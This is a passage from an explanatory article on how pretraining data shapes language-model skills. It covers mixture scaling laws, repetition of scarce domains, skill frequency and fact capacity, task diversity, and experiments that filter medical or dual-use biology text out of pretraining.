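The first part is the Chinchilla law as before. In the second, $h_i$ is the mixture weight of domain *i*, and the *k* weights add up to 1. $C_i$ measures how much that domain helps with the text being predicted, and $\gamma_i$ sets how quickly the benefit grows with the weight. Each kind of target text has its own constants, since training on code helps more with predicting code than with predicting novels.

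In this additive law, the best mixture is the same for every model size and training length because the weights appear in a separate term. Shukor and colleagues also fitted a joint law in which the Chinchilla constants *A* and *B* depend on the weights too, so the best mixture can change with scale.

A two-domain example shows how a developer would use the additive law. Let *h* be the share of code and 1 − *h* the share of web text, and suppose that small runs gave these mixture terms (the constants are invented):

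$$\text{code: } \frac{1}{8\sqrt{h} + 2\sqrt{1-h}} \qquad \text{web: } \frac{1}{\sqrt{h} + 4\sqrt{1-h}}$$

| Share of code | Added loss on code | Added loss on web text | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.750 |
| 10% | 0.226 | 0.243 | 0.469 |
| 38% | 0.154 | 0.266 | 0.419 |
| 60% | 0.134 | 0.303 | 0.437 |

Adding a little code to the training data lowers the loss on both code and web text. Beyond about 6% code, adding more makes the model worse at web text, but the sum of the two losses is lowest at 38%. For a developer who cares three times as much about code as about web text, the best share is about 57%.

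These changes can also be expressed in units of compute. For the earlier model with 10 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens, going from 10% to 38% code lowers the loss on code as much as 4.3 times the compute would, if the model's size and data terms apply to both domains. Under the same assumption, the developer would need 1.5 times the compute to undo the damage to web text. The change therefore has a compute multiplier above 1 for code and below 1 for web text.

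### How well small runs predict large ones

For language models, Shukor and colleagues used SlimPajama, a public corpus of 627 billion tokens in seven domains. They trained models with 412 million to 1.4 billion parameters on up to 60 mixtures per size, then fitted one law for each domain to predict the loss on that domain. To find the best mixture, they searched for the weights that minimized the sum of the predicted losses.

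They tested the laws on models with 3 billion parameters and mixtures not used in the fit. The additive law's average error was 1.4%, ranging from 0.3% on C4 to 4.5% on Wikipedia. The joint law's average error was 1.3%, with a lower error on Wikipedia (2.1%) but a higher one on GitHub code (2.5%, compared with 1.2% for the additive law). The 4.5% error is nearly as large as the 5% drop in loss from ten times the compute in the Chinchilla example. It may matter less for choosing a mixture, since a law that is wrong by the same amount for every mixture still ranks them correctly.

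The more useful test is whether the recommended mixtures make better models. Shukor and colleagues trained four models, each with 7 billion parameters and 150 billion tokens. One used SlimPajama's standard proportions, and one gave all seven domains equal weight. The third used the weights that minimise average loss over the seven domains. For the fourth, they minimised the loss on OpenHermes, a small, high-quality dataset normally used in post-training. These are the weights in percent:

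| Mixture | Common Crawl | C4 | Stack Exchange | arXiv | GitHub | Books | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 52.2 | 26.7 | 3.3 | 4.6 | 5.2 | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| Equal | 14.3 | 14.3 | 14.3 | 14.3 | 14.3 | 14.3 | 14.3 |
| Best for average loss | 12.1 | 25.1 | 17.9 | 9.6 | 8.0 | 9.5 | 17.0 |
| Best for OpenHermes | 36.9 | 27.8 | 13.5 | 9.4 | 6.6 | 4.8 | 1.0 |

All four models used the same compute, so differences in score come from the mixture or from chance:

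| Mixture | CORE (median of many tests) | MMLU | BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 52 | 25 | 51 | 43 | 71 |
| Equal | 53 | 30 | 46 | 40 | 70 |
| Best for average loss | 56 | 32 | 60 | 40 | 72 |
| Best for OpenHermes | 58 | 37 | 67 | 40 | 72 |

With the standard mixture, the model did no better than guessing on MMLU. With the OpenHermes mixture, it scored 12 points higher. That mixture had less ordinary web text and about four times as much text from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. HellaSwag scores hardly changed, and ARC-Challenge scores fell slightly. Mizrahi and colleagues found that filters also affected benchmarks unevenly.

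The OpenHermes law gave Wikipedia a weight of zero, which the researchers raised to 1%. The resulting model still got the best score on a knowledge test, which seems odd and is a reason not to read too much into any single weight. The researchers also did only one run per mixture. The BoolQ scores look especially noisy, since the model with equal weights did worse than random guessing.

Together, the small runs took about 2.5 × 10²² FLOP, four times as much as one of the 7-billion-parameter runs they were meant to improve. That is too much compute to spend on improving a single model of that size. But a developer could use far fewer runs, because the researchers found that about 10 to 20 mixtures were enough for a good fit. The compute also matters less for a larger model, since the full set of small runs equals only about 2% of the pretraining compute of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo.

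If the best mixture changed a lot with scale, small runs would be a poor guide to choosing a large model's mixture. Shukor and colleagues looked for such a change in models that learn from both text and images. According to the joint law, larger models should train on more plain text, and longer runs should use fewer documents that mix text and images. Yet models of up to 8 billion parameters did about as well on the additive law's single mixture as on mixtures tailored to their size. So there's some evidence that a good mixture for a small model remains good for one about ten times larger, but no evidence that this holds for frontier models.

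### Why the best mixture differs from the target

For a developer who cares equally about seven domains, the law's best training weights were unequal, ranging from 8% for GitHub to 25% for C4. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (Dai and Zheng, 2026) gives a theory of why.

They assume that predicting each domain takes many skills, a few common and most of them rare. All domains share the common skills, such as grammar, but each has its own rare ones. A model only has room for a limited number of skills. If it learns the $x_i$ most common skills of domain *i*, the ones it misses add a loss of $c_i x_i^{-b_i}$, where $c_i$ and $b_i$ are constants. Training divides the room between domains to minimise

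$$\sum_i h_i\, c_i\, x_i^{-b_i}$$

When this sum is at its minimum, learning one more skill would lower it by the same amount in every domain. For two domains with the same $c_i$ and with $b_i = 1$, this makes $x_i$ proportional to the square root of $h_i$ (ignoring the shared skills). If one domain has 80% of the text and the other 20%, the ratio is 2 to 1, so the smaller domain gets a third of the capacity. Raising one domain's weight takes capacity from all the others. Spam and useful text compete in the same way in Mohri's model.

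If competition for room were all that mattered, the best training mixture would always equal the target mixture. Dai and Zheng therefore add a term for how well the model learns the skills it has room for:

$$L_i \approx c_i\, x_i^{-b_i} + A_i\,(D h_i)^{-a_i} + E_i$$

A model trained on $D$ tokens, with a share $h_i$ from domain *i*, sees $D h_i$ tokens from that domain. Some domains need more examples than others, so it helps to give them more weight than their importance alone would justify. If this is right, this extra weight should shrink as $D$ grows with model size fixed. A heavily over-trained small model should then do best with a mixture close to its target.

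The theory fits existing data well. Dai and Zheng used 64 models with a billion parameters each, trained on different mixtures of 17 domains from the Pile, and predicted the losses of models they had left out of the fit. The theory's average error was 1.5%, compared with 2.2% for Shukor's additive law and 6.5% for RegMix. Part of its advantage over the additive law may come from having 85 constants to estimate instead of 595. The additive law needs 35 constants for each domain's loss, which is a lot to fit with fewer than 64 models. On the four-domain data that Shukor's team used to compare its law with RegMix, the additive law's error was below 0.2% and RegMix's was around 1%.

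The assumption that domains don't share rare skills is false, since a page about physics and a page of code can both require calculus. In a simulation, however, the fit stayed accurate when domains shared up to 40% of their rare skills.

### Whether these methods beat equal weights

A simpler alternative to all these methods is to sample every domain equally. *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026) reports that *Aioli*, a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, found no earlier method that consistently did better than equal sampling. This raises doubts about spending compute to find the perfect mixture.

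The mixture can still matter, because equal weights are a drastic change from the natural proportions. In SlimPajama, they almost quadruple Wikipedia's share and cut Common Crawl's from 52% to 14%, and the resulting model scored 5 points higher on MMLU than the standard one. Equal weights also depend on how the data is divided into domains. C4 and Common Crawl are both web text, so combining them into one domain would reduce the web's share from two-sevenths to one-sixth.

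Dai and Zheng's theory suggests why equal weights are hard to beat when the goal is an average over all domains. Equal weights would be optimal if competition for room were the only factor, so another mixture can improve on them only through the second term. There should be more to gain when the developer has a different target. The results for the 7-billion-parameter models fit this, as the mixture for average loss beat equal weights by 3 points on CORE and 2 on MMLU, while the OpenHermes mixture beat them by 5 and 7.

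Newer methods have also done better in direct comparisons. Dai and Zheng report that models trained on their recommended mixtures had lower loss than models trained with equal weights or with mixtures from four other laws. But these models had only hundreds of millions of parameters, and Dai and Zheng, like Shukor's team, were testing their own method on a few public corpora. It is reasonable to expect a gain over equal weights for a specific target, but not yet every time.

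### When a valuable domain is small

Shukor's law assumes an unlimited supply of text from each domain, which is unrealistic for the best sources. Wikipedia makes up 3.8% of SlimPajama, or about 24 billion tokens. Giving it a 17% weight in a run of 33 trillion tokens, the length of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's, would mean repeating it about 235 times.

Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, studied this problem in more than 2,000 runs with models of 101 to 805 million parameters. In most of their experiments, a small amount of text in one language, such as German, was mixed with English web text that never ran out. If the small domain has *U* distinct tokens and weight *h*, the number of passes over it is

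$$r = \frac{hD}{U}$$

Too few passes over the German data leave the model with little training in German, and too many make it overfit. The best number of passes grew with the length of the run and reached 15 to 20. It was lower for larger German corpora and, in runs of the same length, for larger models.

Sedova and colleagues contrast this with the usual advice to make at most four passes, though Muennighoff's team found worthwhile gains up to about sixteen. Still, mixing seems to make repetition safer, because the English text keeps giving the model new material, which limits overfitting.

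Longer runs therefore need smaller weights for a scarce domain. With 50 million German tokens, the best weight was 9.5% for the 101-million-parameter model and 1.9% for a 539-million-parameter model, which trained about five times as long. Both weights amount to roughly 20 passes over the German data. For Wikipedia in the 33-trillion-token run, 20 passes would mean a weight of 1.4%, far below the 17% given by the law without repetition.

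To predict the best weight, Sedova and colleagues discount repeated German tokens with Muennighoff's formula for *D*′ and count English tokens in full:

$$D_{\text{eff}} = (1-h)D + \tau D', \qquad L = E + \frac{A}{D_{\text{eff}}^{\alpha}} + \gamma h$$

The constant τ is the value of a German token relative to an English one for predicting German, and γ*h* is a penalty for giving the small domain a large weight. For a fixed *h*, $D_{\text{eff}}$ only grows as training continues, so the formula cannot predict the rise in loss that occurred in the runs with too much repetition.

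The formula still produces much better weights than one that treats repeated text as new. For each recommended weight, the researchers calculated the share of training tokens wasted compared with the best weight they had found. The median was 26% for their formula and 88% for the other. At 88%, a run with the best mixture would have reached the same loss with about an eighth of the compute. Their formula was less reliable for a model larger than any used to fit it, where its recommended weights wasted 58% of tokens for German and 24% for mathematical text.

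A developer can sometimes enlarge the valuable domain by being less selective. In another experiment, the small domain was the top 1% of a web corpus by quality score, about 26 million tokens. The best loss by 30 billion training tokens was 2.80 with this text and 2.33 with the larger set between the 90th and 99th percentiles, even though the larger set's average page was worse. When Sedova and colleagues cut several such sets to the same size, the most strictly selected one did best. So quality matters most once there is enough text to avoid heavy repetition.

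The German experiments also allow a rough comparison of text with compute. These are average scores on seven benchmarks in German:

| Model | 50 million distinct German tokens | 1 billion distinct German tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 101 million parameters | 37.2% | 38.6% |
| 539 million parameters | 38.8% | 42.6% |

For the small model, twenty times as much distinct German text helped about as much as switching to the larger model, whose full run takes about 28 times the compute. Combining the two gave the largest gain. The extra text raised the larger model's score by 3.8 points, compared with 1.4 for the smaller one. All the scores are low, and on some tests they are close to chance, so differences of a point mean little.

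## How frequency and diversity in the data determine which skills are learned

Mixture weights set how often a model trains on each domain, but predicting text in a single domain takes thousands of skills. Some help predict almost every web page, while others help with one page in a million. A model of fixed size can't learn them all, so which ones it learns depends on how often each appears in the text and in how many different forms.

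### Skills in order of use

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed a simple account of this. They assume that what a network learns comes in indivisible pieces, called quanta. A quantum might be a single fact or a rule such as continuing a numbered list. At any moment the network either has a quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently used ones first. They also assume that the frequencies follow a power law, so the share of predictions that rely on the *k*-th most used quantum is

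$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

If every quantum lowers the loss by the same amount wherever it applies, a network that has learned the first *n* of them has a loss of about

$$L_n \approx L_\infty + c\,n^{-\alpha}$$

where $L_\infty$ is the loss with every quantum learned and *c* is a constant. The average loss therefore falls along a smooth curve even though the network learns each skill abruptly.

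Suppose that α is 1, that each skill takes up 1,000 parameters and 100 training examples, and that learning it cuts the loss from 1 to 0 on the predictions that need it (all invented numbers):

| Parameters | Skills learned | Use of the rarest one | Training examples needed | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 1 in 160 predictions | 16,000 | 0.058 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 1 in 16,000 | 1.6 million | 0.0061 |
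| 1 million | 1,000 | 1 in 1.6 million | 160 million | 0.00061 |

To get from the tenth skill to the hundredth, a developer needs ten times the parameters and 100 times the examples, which together require 1,000 times the compute. The developer could instead make the hundredth skill slightly more than 100 times as common in the training text. The smallest network would then learn it with no extra compute, but would no longer have room for the tenth skill.

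Michaud and colleagues built an artificial dataset that meets their assumptions. It has 500 subtasks, some far more common than others, and each asks whether three particular bits in a string of 100 add up to an odd or even number. As the networks and datasets grew, the networks went quite suddenly from failing a subtask to solving it, roughly in order from the most common subtask to the least, while the average loss fell smoothly.

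Real text fits this pattern less closely. In Pythia, a family of language models trained on the Pile, loss fell with model size at an exponent α of about 0.083. This implies that the hundredth most common skill is only 12 times as rare as the tenth, so reaching it takes about 120 times the compute rather than 1,000. But the loss on most tokens fell at several model sizes rather than at just one. Either predicting those tokens takes several skills, or learning is gradual. Michaud and colleagues say their assumption that skills are discrete is probably their riskiest.

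"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" tried to find quanta, or discrete skills, in the smallest Pythia model by grouping 10,000 tokens according to how similarly they would change the model's parameters. The sizes of the groups fell off as a power law with an exponent of about 1.24, compared with a predicted 1.08. The paper puts the uncertainty in the exponent at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with the theory but is only a weak test of it.

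Frequency is probably not the only thing that determines the order in which models learn skills. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) argues that learning time is inversely proportional to frequency only under the simplest optimiser. It proposes an alternative, the Domino model, in which the number of skills learned grows in proportion to training steps. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites evidence that language models learn component tasks before the tasks composed of them. A model could therefore learn a fairly common skill late if that skill depends on others.

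### Why small models miss rare skills

More text can't always make up for a small model. With the refitted Chinchilla constants, a model with 1 billion parameters and unlimited text would reach a loss of 2.18, while one with 10 billion parameters reaches 2.13 after 200 billion tokens. No model with fewer than about 1.5 billion parameters could match that lower loss, however much text it was trained on.

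Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, investigated which part of the text a small model misses. They began with networks trained on a mixture of 32 simple regression tasks. Each task needs certain features, and the value of a feature is

$$u = \pi\lambda$$

where π is the share of the data that comes from the task and λ is how much the feature reduces the error on it. A network with room for *N* features ends up with the *N* most valuable ones, much as in Mohri's linear model of useful text and spam.

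As a result, a network learns a rare task only if the task's share of the data exceeds a threshold. Suppose the common tasks have features worth 0.40, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.02, and a rare task has one feature with a λ of 1. A network with room for four features learns the rare task only if it makes up more than 5% of the data. With room for five, the threshold falls to 2%. Below the threshold, longer training doesn't help, because updates from the common tasks eventually overwrite whatever the network has learned about the rare one.

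Huang and colleagues tested this by presenting the rare task only in bursts, keeping the total number of examples the same. Narrow networks learned a little from each burst and lost it before the next one. Wide networks retained more and built on it. They had already learned the common tasks well, so those tasks caused only weak updates.

The same pattern appeared in real pretraining. Huang's team trained OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text, and inserted made-up tasks at controlled frequencies. One task was to compare two tokens by a hidden ordering of 100 tokens, and the other was modular addition. Only the larger models learned the rarer versions. They also solved pairs held back from training, so they had learned the rule and not just the examples. The models learned less when the examples came in bursts 100 batches apart than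 when the same number were spread evenly.

This is good evidence that the mechanism exists outside toy networks, though both inserted tasks are only three tokens long. The team also didn't test over-trained models, so it's unclear how many rare skills today's small models pick up from their very long training runs. Huang and colleagues suggest that when a developer knows it wants a skill, raising that skill's frequency in the data may be cheaper than enlarging the model.

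### How many facts fit in a parameter

Recall of facts is the easiest skill to measure. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) generated biographies of up to 20 million imaginary people, each with a random birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer, and a workplace determined by the employer. Because the five random details are independent, they could calculate how many bits a model must have stored to recall them as accurately as it did.

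Models trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter, regardless of depth, width or dataset size. With 100 exposures, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which the researchers estimate is more than English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. At roughly 50 bits per person, that is enough for about 280 million of the biographies. This is an extrapolation, since even the 20 million biographies need only about 500 million parameters at the same 2-bit rate.

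*How much can language models memorize?* gives a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter. That figure covers everything a model retains about a dataset when there is nothing to generalise from, while Allen-Zhu and Li count only the facts, so the two numbers don't really conflict.

Mixtures of experts stored facts almost as well as dense models with the same total number of parameters. With 32 experts per layer, they used only 8.8% of their parameters on each token, but their capacity per parameter was only 1.3 times lower after 1,000 exposures. This fits the DeepSeek-V4 results, in which the model with more total parameters did much better on factual questions.

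Junk text had a drastic effect. Allen-Zhu and Li made seven-eighths of the training tokens biographies from a pool of 100 million other people, so large that each person hardly ever appeared. They trained for eight times as long, so that the useful biographies still got 100 exposures each. These are the capacities for useful facts, compared with 100 exposures and no junk:

| Exposures to each useful fact | Training length | Capacity |
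|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 times | 20 times lower |
| 300 | 24 times | 3 times lower |
| 600 | 48 times | 1.5 times lower |
| 1,000 | 80 times | 1.3 times lower |

For storing facts, 80 times the compute did not quite make up for the junk data. When the junk consisted of biographies of only 1,000 people, repeated many times, it did no harm, presumably because the model learned them early and they then stopped causing large updates.

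Junk data is probably most harmful when a model can't tell it apart from good text. This could explain why Mohri and colleagues found that large enough models could train on spam and shuffled pages with little or no damage, while Allen-Zhu and Li found a 20-fold loss at 100 exposures. The spam in the first study looked different from the useful text, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li's junk was the same kind of text as the useful biographies. When Allen-Zhu and Li put a special token in front of every useful biography, the loss shrank to twofold at 100 exposures and disappeared at 300. A web address at the top of each page could serve the same purpose in real pretraining.

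### Frequency against size in finished models

Finished models show the same trade-off between frequency and size. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, then checked the answers against databases of real publications. Some topics had millions of publications and some had fewer than 50. For 16 dense models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, they fitted

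$$\text{quality} = \sigma(a\log_{10}P + b\log_{10}S + c)$$

where *P* is the number of parameters, *S* is the number of publications on the topic and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. The two quantities explained 60% of the variation in quality, and 74% to 94% within a single family of models.

In linear fits, ten times the parameters raised quality by about 0.22 for Llama models, and ten times the publications raised it by about 0.08 across all the families. A tenfold larger model therefore improved recall as much as a literature about 600 times larger. This comparison understates the effect of frequency, because a larger literature mostly contains new papers rather than more mentions of the old ones. Repeating the same references in the training text would presumably help much more.

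Extra parameters help most with rare facts. *From Data to Knowledge* (Christoph, Ploner and colleagues, 2025) compared models of several sizes and designs trained on the same text, and counted how often each fact occurred in it. Most of the models did about equally well on frequent facts but differed notably on infrequent ones. According to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), an earlier study by Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy on rare facts rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size within one model family.

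### When variety makes a model generalise

A model can train on many examples of one kind of problem and still only memorise the cases. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) studies how much variety is needed to prevent this. It uses in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in its prompt without a change to its parameters.

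Each task is a hidden list of eight weights. The prompt has up to 16 examples, each with eight input numbers and an output, which is the weighted sum of the inputs plus some noise. The model has to predict the output for each new set of inputs. It could memorize the lists of weights from training and choose those that fit the examples, which works only for tasks seen in training. Or it could estimate the weights from the examples by ridge regression, a standard statistical method that works for any task.

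The researchers kept the total at 128 million training sequences and varied the number of different tasks. With up to 64 tasks, the transformer behaved as if it had remembered them all, and it did badly on new ones. As the number of tasks rose, it improved on new tasks. Its behaviour changed sharply between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below that threshold, more sequences per task pushed the model further towards remembering, while above it they pushed the model towards ridge regression, including on tasks it had never seen.

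More compute therefore did not make up for a lack of variety. Adding layers or widening them raised the threshold, so larger models needed more tasks before they generalised. Extra capacity helps a model retain rare items, which seems to keep memorisation workable for longer. Weight decay lowered the threshold, just as it reduced overfitting in Kim and colleagues' experiments with limited text.

Later theoretical work supports the general finding. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that the threshold remains when some kinds of task are more common than others. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) shows that training on diverse tasks can let a model solve problems that could not have appeared in training. Both papers study simple mathematical tasks. Nobody can count the tasks in a web crawl, so the figure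 of about 16,000 to 32,000 tasks has no direct equivalent for language models.

Results from experiments with text are more mixed. In *Physics of Language Models*, variety clearly helped. When each biography always had the same wording, models could memorise it but answer almost no questions about it, even after fine-tuning on similar questions. Varied wording fixed this and slightly increased the number of facts stored. In *Facts in Stats* (2025), which embedded facts in varying numbers of templates, small transformers trained on more diverse text did better only if they trained for long enough. A developer who tests a diverse corpus in short runs could therefore wrongly reject it.

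When the number of words is fixed, more varied data may improve some skills and not others. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) describes 189 training runs, each on 100,000 words of transcripts from a varying number of children. Doubling the number of children lowered the loss on unseen text by about 0.09 bits per word but had no clear effect on a grammar test. With 250,000 words, the gain in grammar looked larger but was still uncertain. Differences in word frequencies predicted the loss better than the number of children did, so much of the benefit may come from covering more vocabulary.

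Adding variety can also mean accepting lower-quality text. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) compares ways to use 100 billion training tokens on a German model with 350 million parameters, including broad web text without repeats and about 3.6 passes over 28 billion tokens of dense educational text. Its results favour repetition. Fang and colleagues likewise found that a few passes over a small, high-quality dataset beat a single pass over a larger, less strictly filtered one. Neither result conflicts with the regression experiments, since 28 billion tokens of educational text still contain an enormous variety of problems.

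### Facts and procedures

Language models seem to draw on pretraining text differently when they recall a fact, such as a person's employer, than when they solve an equation. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) examined this in two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. For 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions per model, it ranked 5 million pretraining documents by influence, an estimate of how much the probability of the model's answer would change if a document had been left out of training.

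The 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55% of factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. They almost never contained the answer to a mathematical question, even when it was somewhere in the 5 million documents. Documents that influenced a model's answer to one mathematical question tended to influence its answers to others of the same type with different numbers, which was not true of factual questions. For questions about the slope of a line, the top 100 documents often included code or formulas for calculating it.

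The models seem to have learned methods from many documents and applied them to new numbers, but the tasks were very simple: two-step arithmetic, slopes and linear equations. The documents were only a sample of the pretraining text, about 2.5 billion tokens, so the document with the answer to a factual question may often have been missing, which would make the true contrast larger.

If a procedure is a short rule that covers many cases, it should take less room to store than the same amount of text about unrelated facts. *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence for this by calculating the best model size separately for factual questions and for code. The study trained models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. At a given budget, the best model for factual questions was larger and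 trained on fewer tokens than the best model for general text, while the best model for code was smaller and trained on more tokens.

The standard mixture was 58% knowledge-rich text and 20% code, and this imbalance could have caused the difference between the two skills. To test this, Roberts and colleagues varied the share of knowledge-rich text from 22% to 85% and the share of code from 11% to over 80%. For both skills, the optimal model size grew with the share of relevant text. But at equal shares, factual questions still needed more parameters than code. The team ran this check only at the smallest compute budget, and code is an imperfect stand-in for reasoning in general.

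In the same runs, adding code to the training mixture lowered the loss on code tests by more than moving up to the next compute budget did, so making a skill more frequent in the data can replace some compute. The best model size also depends on which skills the developer measures. Changing the test text shifted the best size by more than 30% at the smallest budget and by more than 10% at the three largest, so no single ratio of tokens to parameters suits every skill.

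Models may be able to learn some procedures from data other than natural text. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that a short warm-up on abstract algorithmic data before ordinary pretraining improved later learning of language, code and mathematics.

### What compute can't supply

More compute can make up for low frequency because a larger model retains more of what it learns from rare examples, and a longer run on new text includes more of them. In 33 trillion tokens, the length of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's run, a fact that occurs once every 10 billion tokens appears about 3,300 times, but one that occurs once every trillion tokens appears only 33 times. Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored 1 bit per parameter at 100 exposures. Tripling the run would bring the rarer fact to about 100 exposures but would take three times the compute. Adding 67 reworded copies of the fact would do the same with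 almost no extra compute, if the developer knew which fact was missing.

If the text gives no hint of a fact, such as someone's birthday, a model of any size can only guess it. But a model that has learned a procedure can apply it to cases that were never in the text. Raventós's transformers solved new regression problems, and Huang's larger models handled pairs of tokens they hadn't trained on. The training data in both experiments, however, included thousands of examples of the same procedure, so neither result suggests that scale alone could produce a procedure the text never demonstrates.

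## What happens when a subject is removed from pretraining

Comparisons between corpora rarely show which text a skill came from, because they differ in many ways at once. To isolate the effect of one subject, researchers train two models with the same design, settings and number of tokens, but leave the subject out of one model's corpus. If only that model lacks a skill, the missing text is almost certainly the reason. Researchers can then train that model on the subject and count the tokens it needs, which shows how much of the skill it had already learned from other text.

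Deletion also makes the corpus smaller, which could lower scores by itself. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) removed the evidence for particular facts from a Persian corpus (8.50% of its tokens) and, as a control, removed a random 7.79% while keeping all the evidence. The control made it possible to attribute the drop in recall to the missing evidence rather than the smaller corpus.

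### A model that never read about dual-use biology

The largest public experiment of this kind is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). It tested whether removing text on dual-use biology, which has both beneficial and dangerous applications, would keep that knowledge out of an openly released model even after others fine-tuned it. The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, using about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP per model.

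The filter has two stages. The first searches each document for key terms that a language model extracted from papers on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the corpus, go straight into the training set. The rest go to a classifier trained partly on expert-labelled examples, and those it classifies as harmless are also kept. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

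The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, which was 8.4% of the main corpus and 9.4% of the smaller, more specialised set used at the end of training. A second version applied the classifier to that final set and removed 5.0% of it, so the classifier cleared nearly half of the flagged documents. Training the filtered models took slightly more than one pass over the remaining text to match the unfiltered model's token count.

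The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general benchmarks: MMLU without its biology subjects, HellaSwag, PIQA, and a reading comprehension test. Knowledge of the removed subject was harder to measure, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the standard multiple-choice benchmark. O'Brien and colleagues therefore also scored each answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives. In that format, the filtered models did no better than chance.

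O'Brien's team then fine-tuned the models on text about the removed subject. The filtered models substantially resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, whereas methods that suppress knowledge after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. Even fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid the suppression methods they tested, but it had no effect on the filtered models. Suppression therefore seems to leave latent knowledge that fine-tuning can bring out, and much less of it seems to remain after filtering. Still, 300 million tokens is only 0.055% of the models' pretraining tokens, and the team acknowledges that this is small in absolute terms.

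### Missing text in units of compute

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, measured the effect of removing a subject from pretraining data as an equivalent loss of compute. They removed medicine from a corpus of educational web pages while trying to preserve biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, each for a compute-optimal length.

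Researchers removing medical text from pretraining data filtered individual tokens as well as whole documents, because medical text is scattered across the web. Only about 23% of documents contained no medical tokens at all, and in the documents that a classifier marked as medical, only half the tokens were medical. Models can also learn from short passages. GPT-2, for example, learned some basic French from French quotations in English pages.

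Rathi and Radford labeled the tokens with a small classifier trained to read the context on both sides of each token, since "virus" could belong to medicine or to computer security. Neither version of their filter trains the model to predict medical tokens. One leaves those tokens in the text for the model to read, and the stricter one replaces them with a placeholder.

The compute calculation compares models with equal loss on medical text. Suppose a model trained on filtered text with compute *C* reaches a certain loss, and unfiltered models need only $C_b$ to reach it. The slowdown is

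$$S = \frac{C}{C_b}$$

This is a compute multiplier in reverse. The 1.8-billion-parameter run took about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP by the 6*ND* rule, so one can also work out the size of the unfiltered model that would match it on medical text:

| Filter | Slowdown | Equivalent unfiltered model |
|---|---|---|
| Whole documents | about 30 | 330 million parameters |
| Tokens, with placeholders | over 7,000 | 22 million parameters |

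The smallest model in the series has 61 million parameters, so the 7,000 figure appears to rely on extrapolating the unfiltered curve below its lowest data point. The slowdown is clearly large, but the estimate of 7,000 is less certain than the estimate of 30.

Both slowdowns grew with model size because loss on medical text fell more slowly with compute when the corpus was filtered. The compute multiplier between LSTMs and transformers grows in the same way. If loss falls with exponent α on the unfiltered corpus and a smaller exponent β on the filtered one, the slowdown is proportional to $C^{1-\beta/\alpha}$, where $C$ is compute. If β were half of α, for example, a hundredfold increase in compute would make the slowdown ten times larger. By contrast, Mohri and colleagues found that ordinary quality filters lose their advantage over the raw crawl as compute grows.

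On these curves, a developer who kept the filtered corpus would need $S^{\alpha/\beta}$ times the compute to match the unfiltered model, rather than $S$ times. With a slowdown $S$ of 7,000 and β at half of α, that is 7,000², or 49 million times the compute. Adding a few medical textbooks to the corpus would be much cheaper than buying that much compute.

When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained on filtered text with placeholders described a cold as a lack of heat, usually below 10°C. It had learned the everyday meaning of "cold" from the text that remained.

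### The cost to neighbouring subjects

No filter can separate medicine from biology perfectly. With 521-million-parameter models, Rathi and Radford tried filters that removed between 3% and 50% of tokens. For the same loss of medical knowledge, filtering individual tokens consistently harmed biology knowledge less than filtering whole documents. In the largest models, both kinds of filter brought scores on two medical exams close to chance. Token filtering slightly lowered scores on biology questions, but scores on other sciences and the humanities stayed about the same.

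Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, repeated the experiment with models of 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters. These are the increases in loss on the correct answers to test questions, relative to an unfiltered model, for the largest size. Both filters removed about 20% of tokens:

| Filter | Medicine | Biology | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole documents | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 |
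| Tokens, with placeholders | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.12 |

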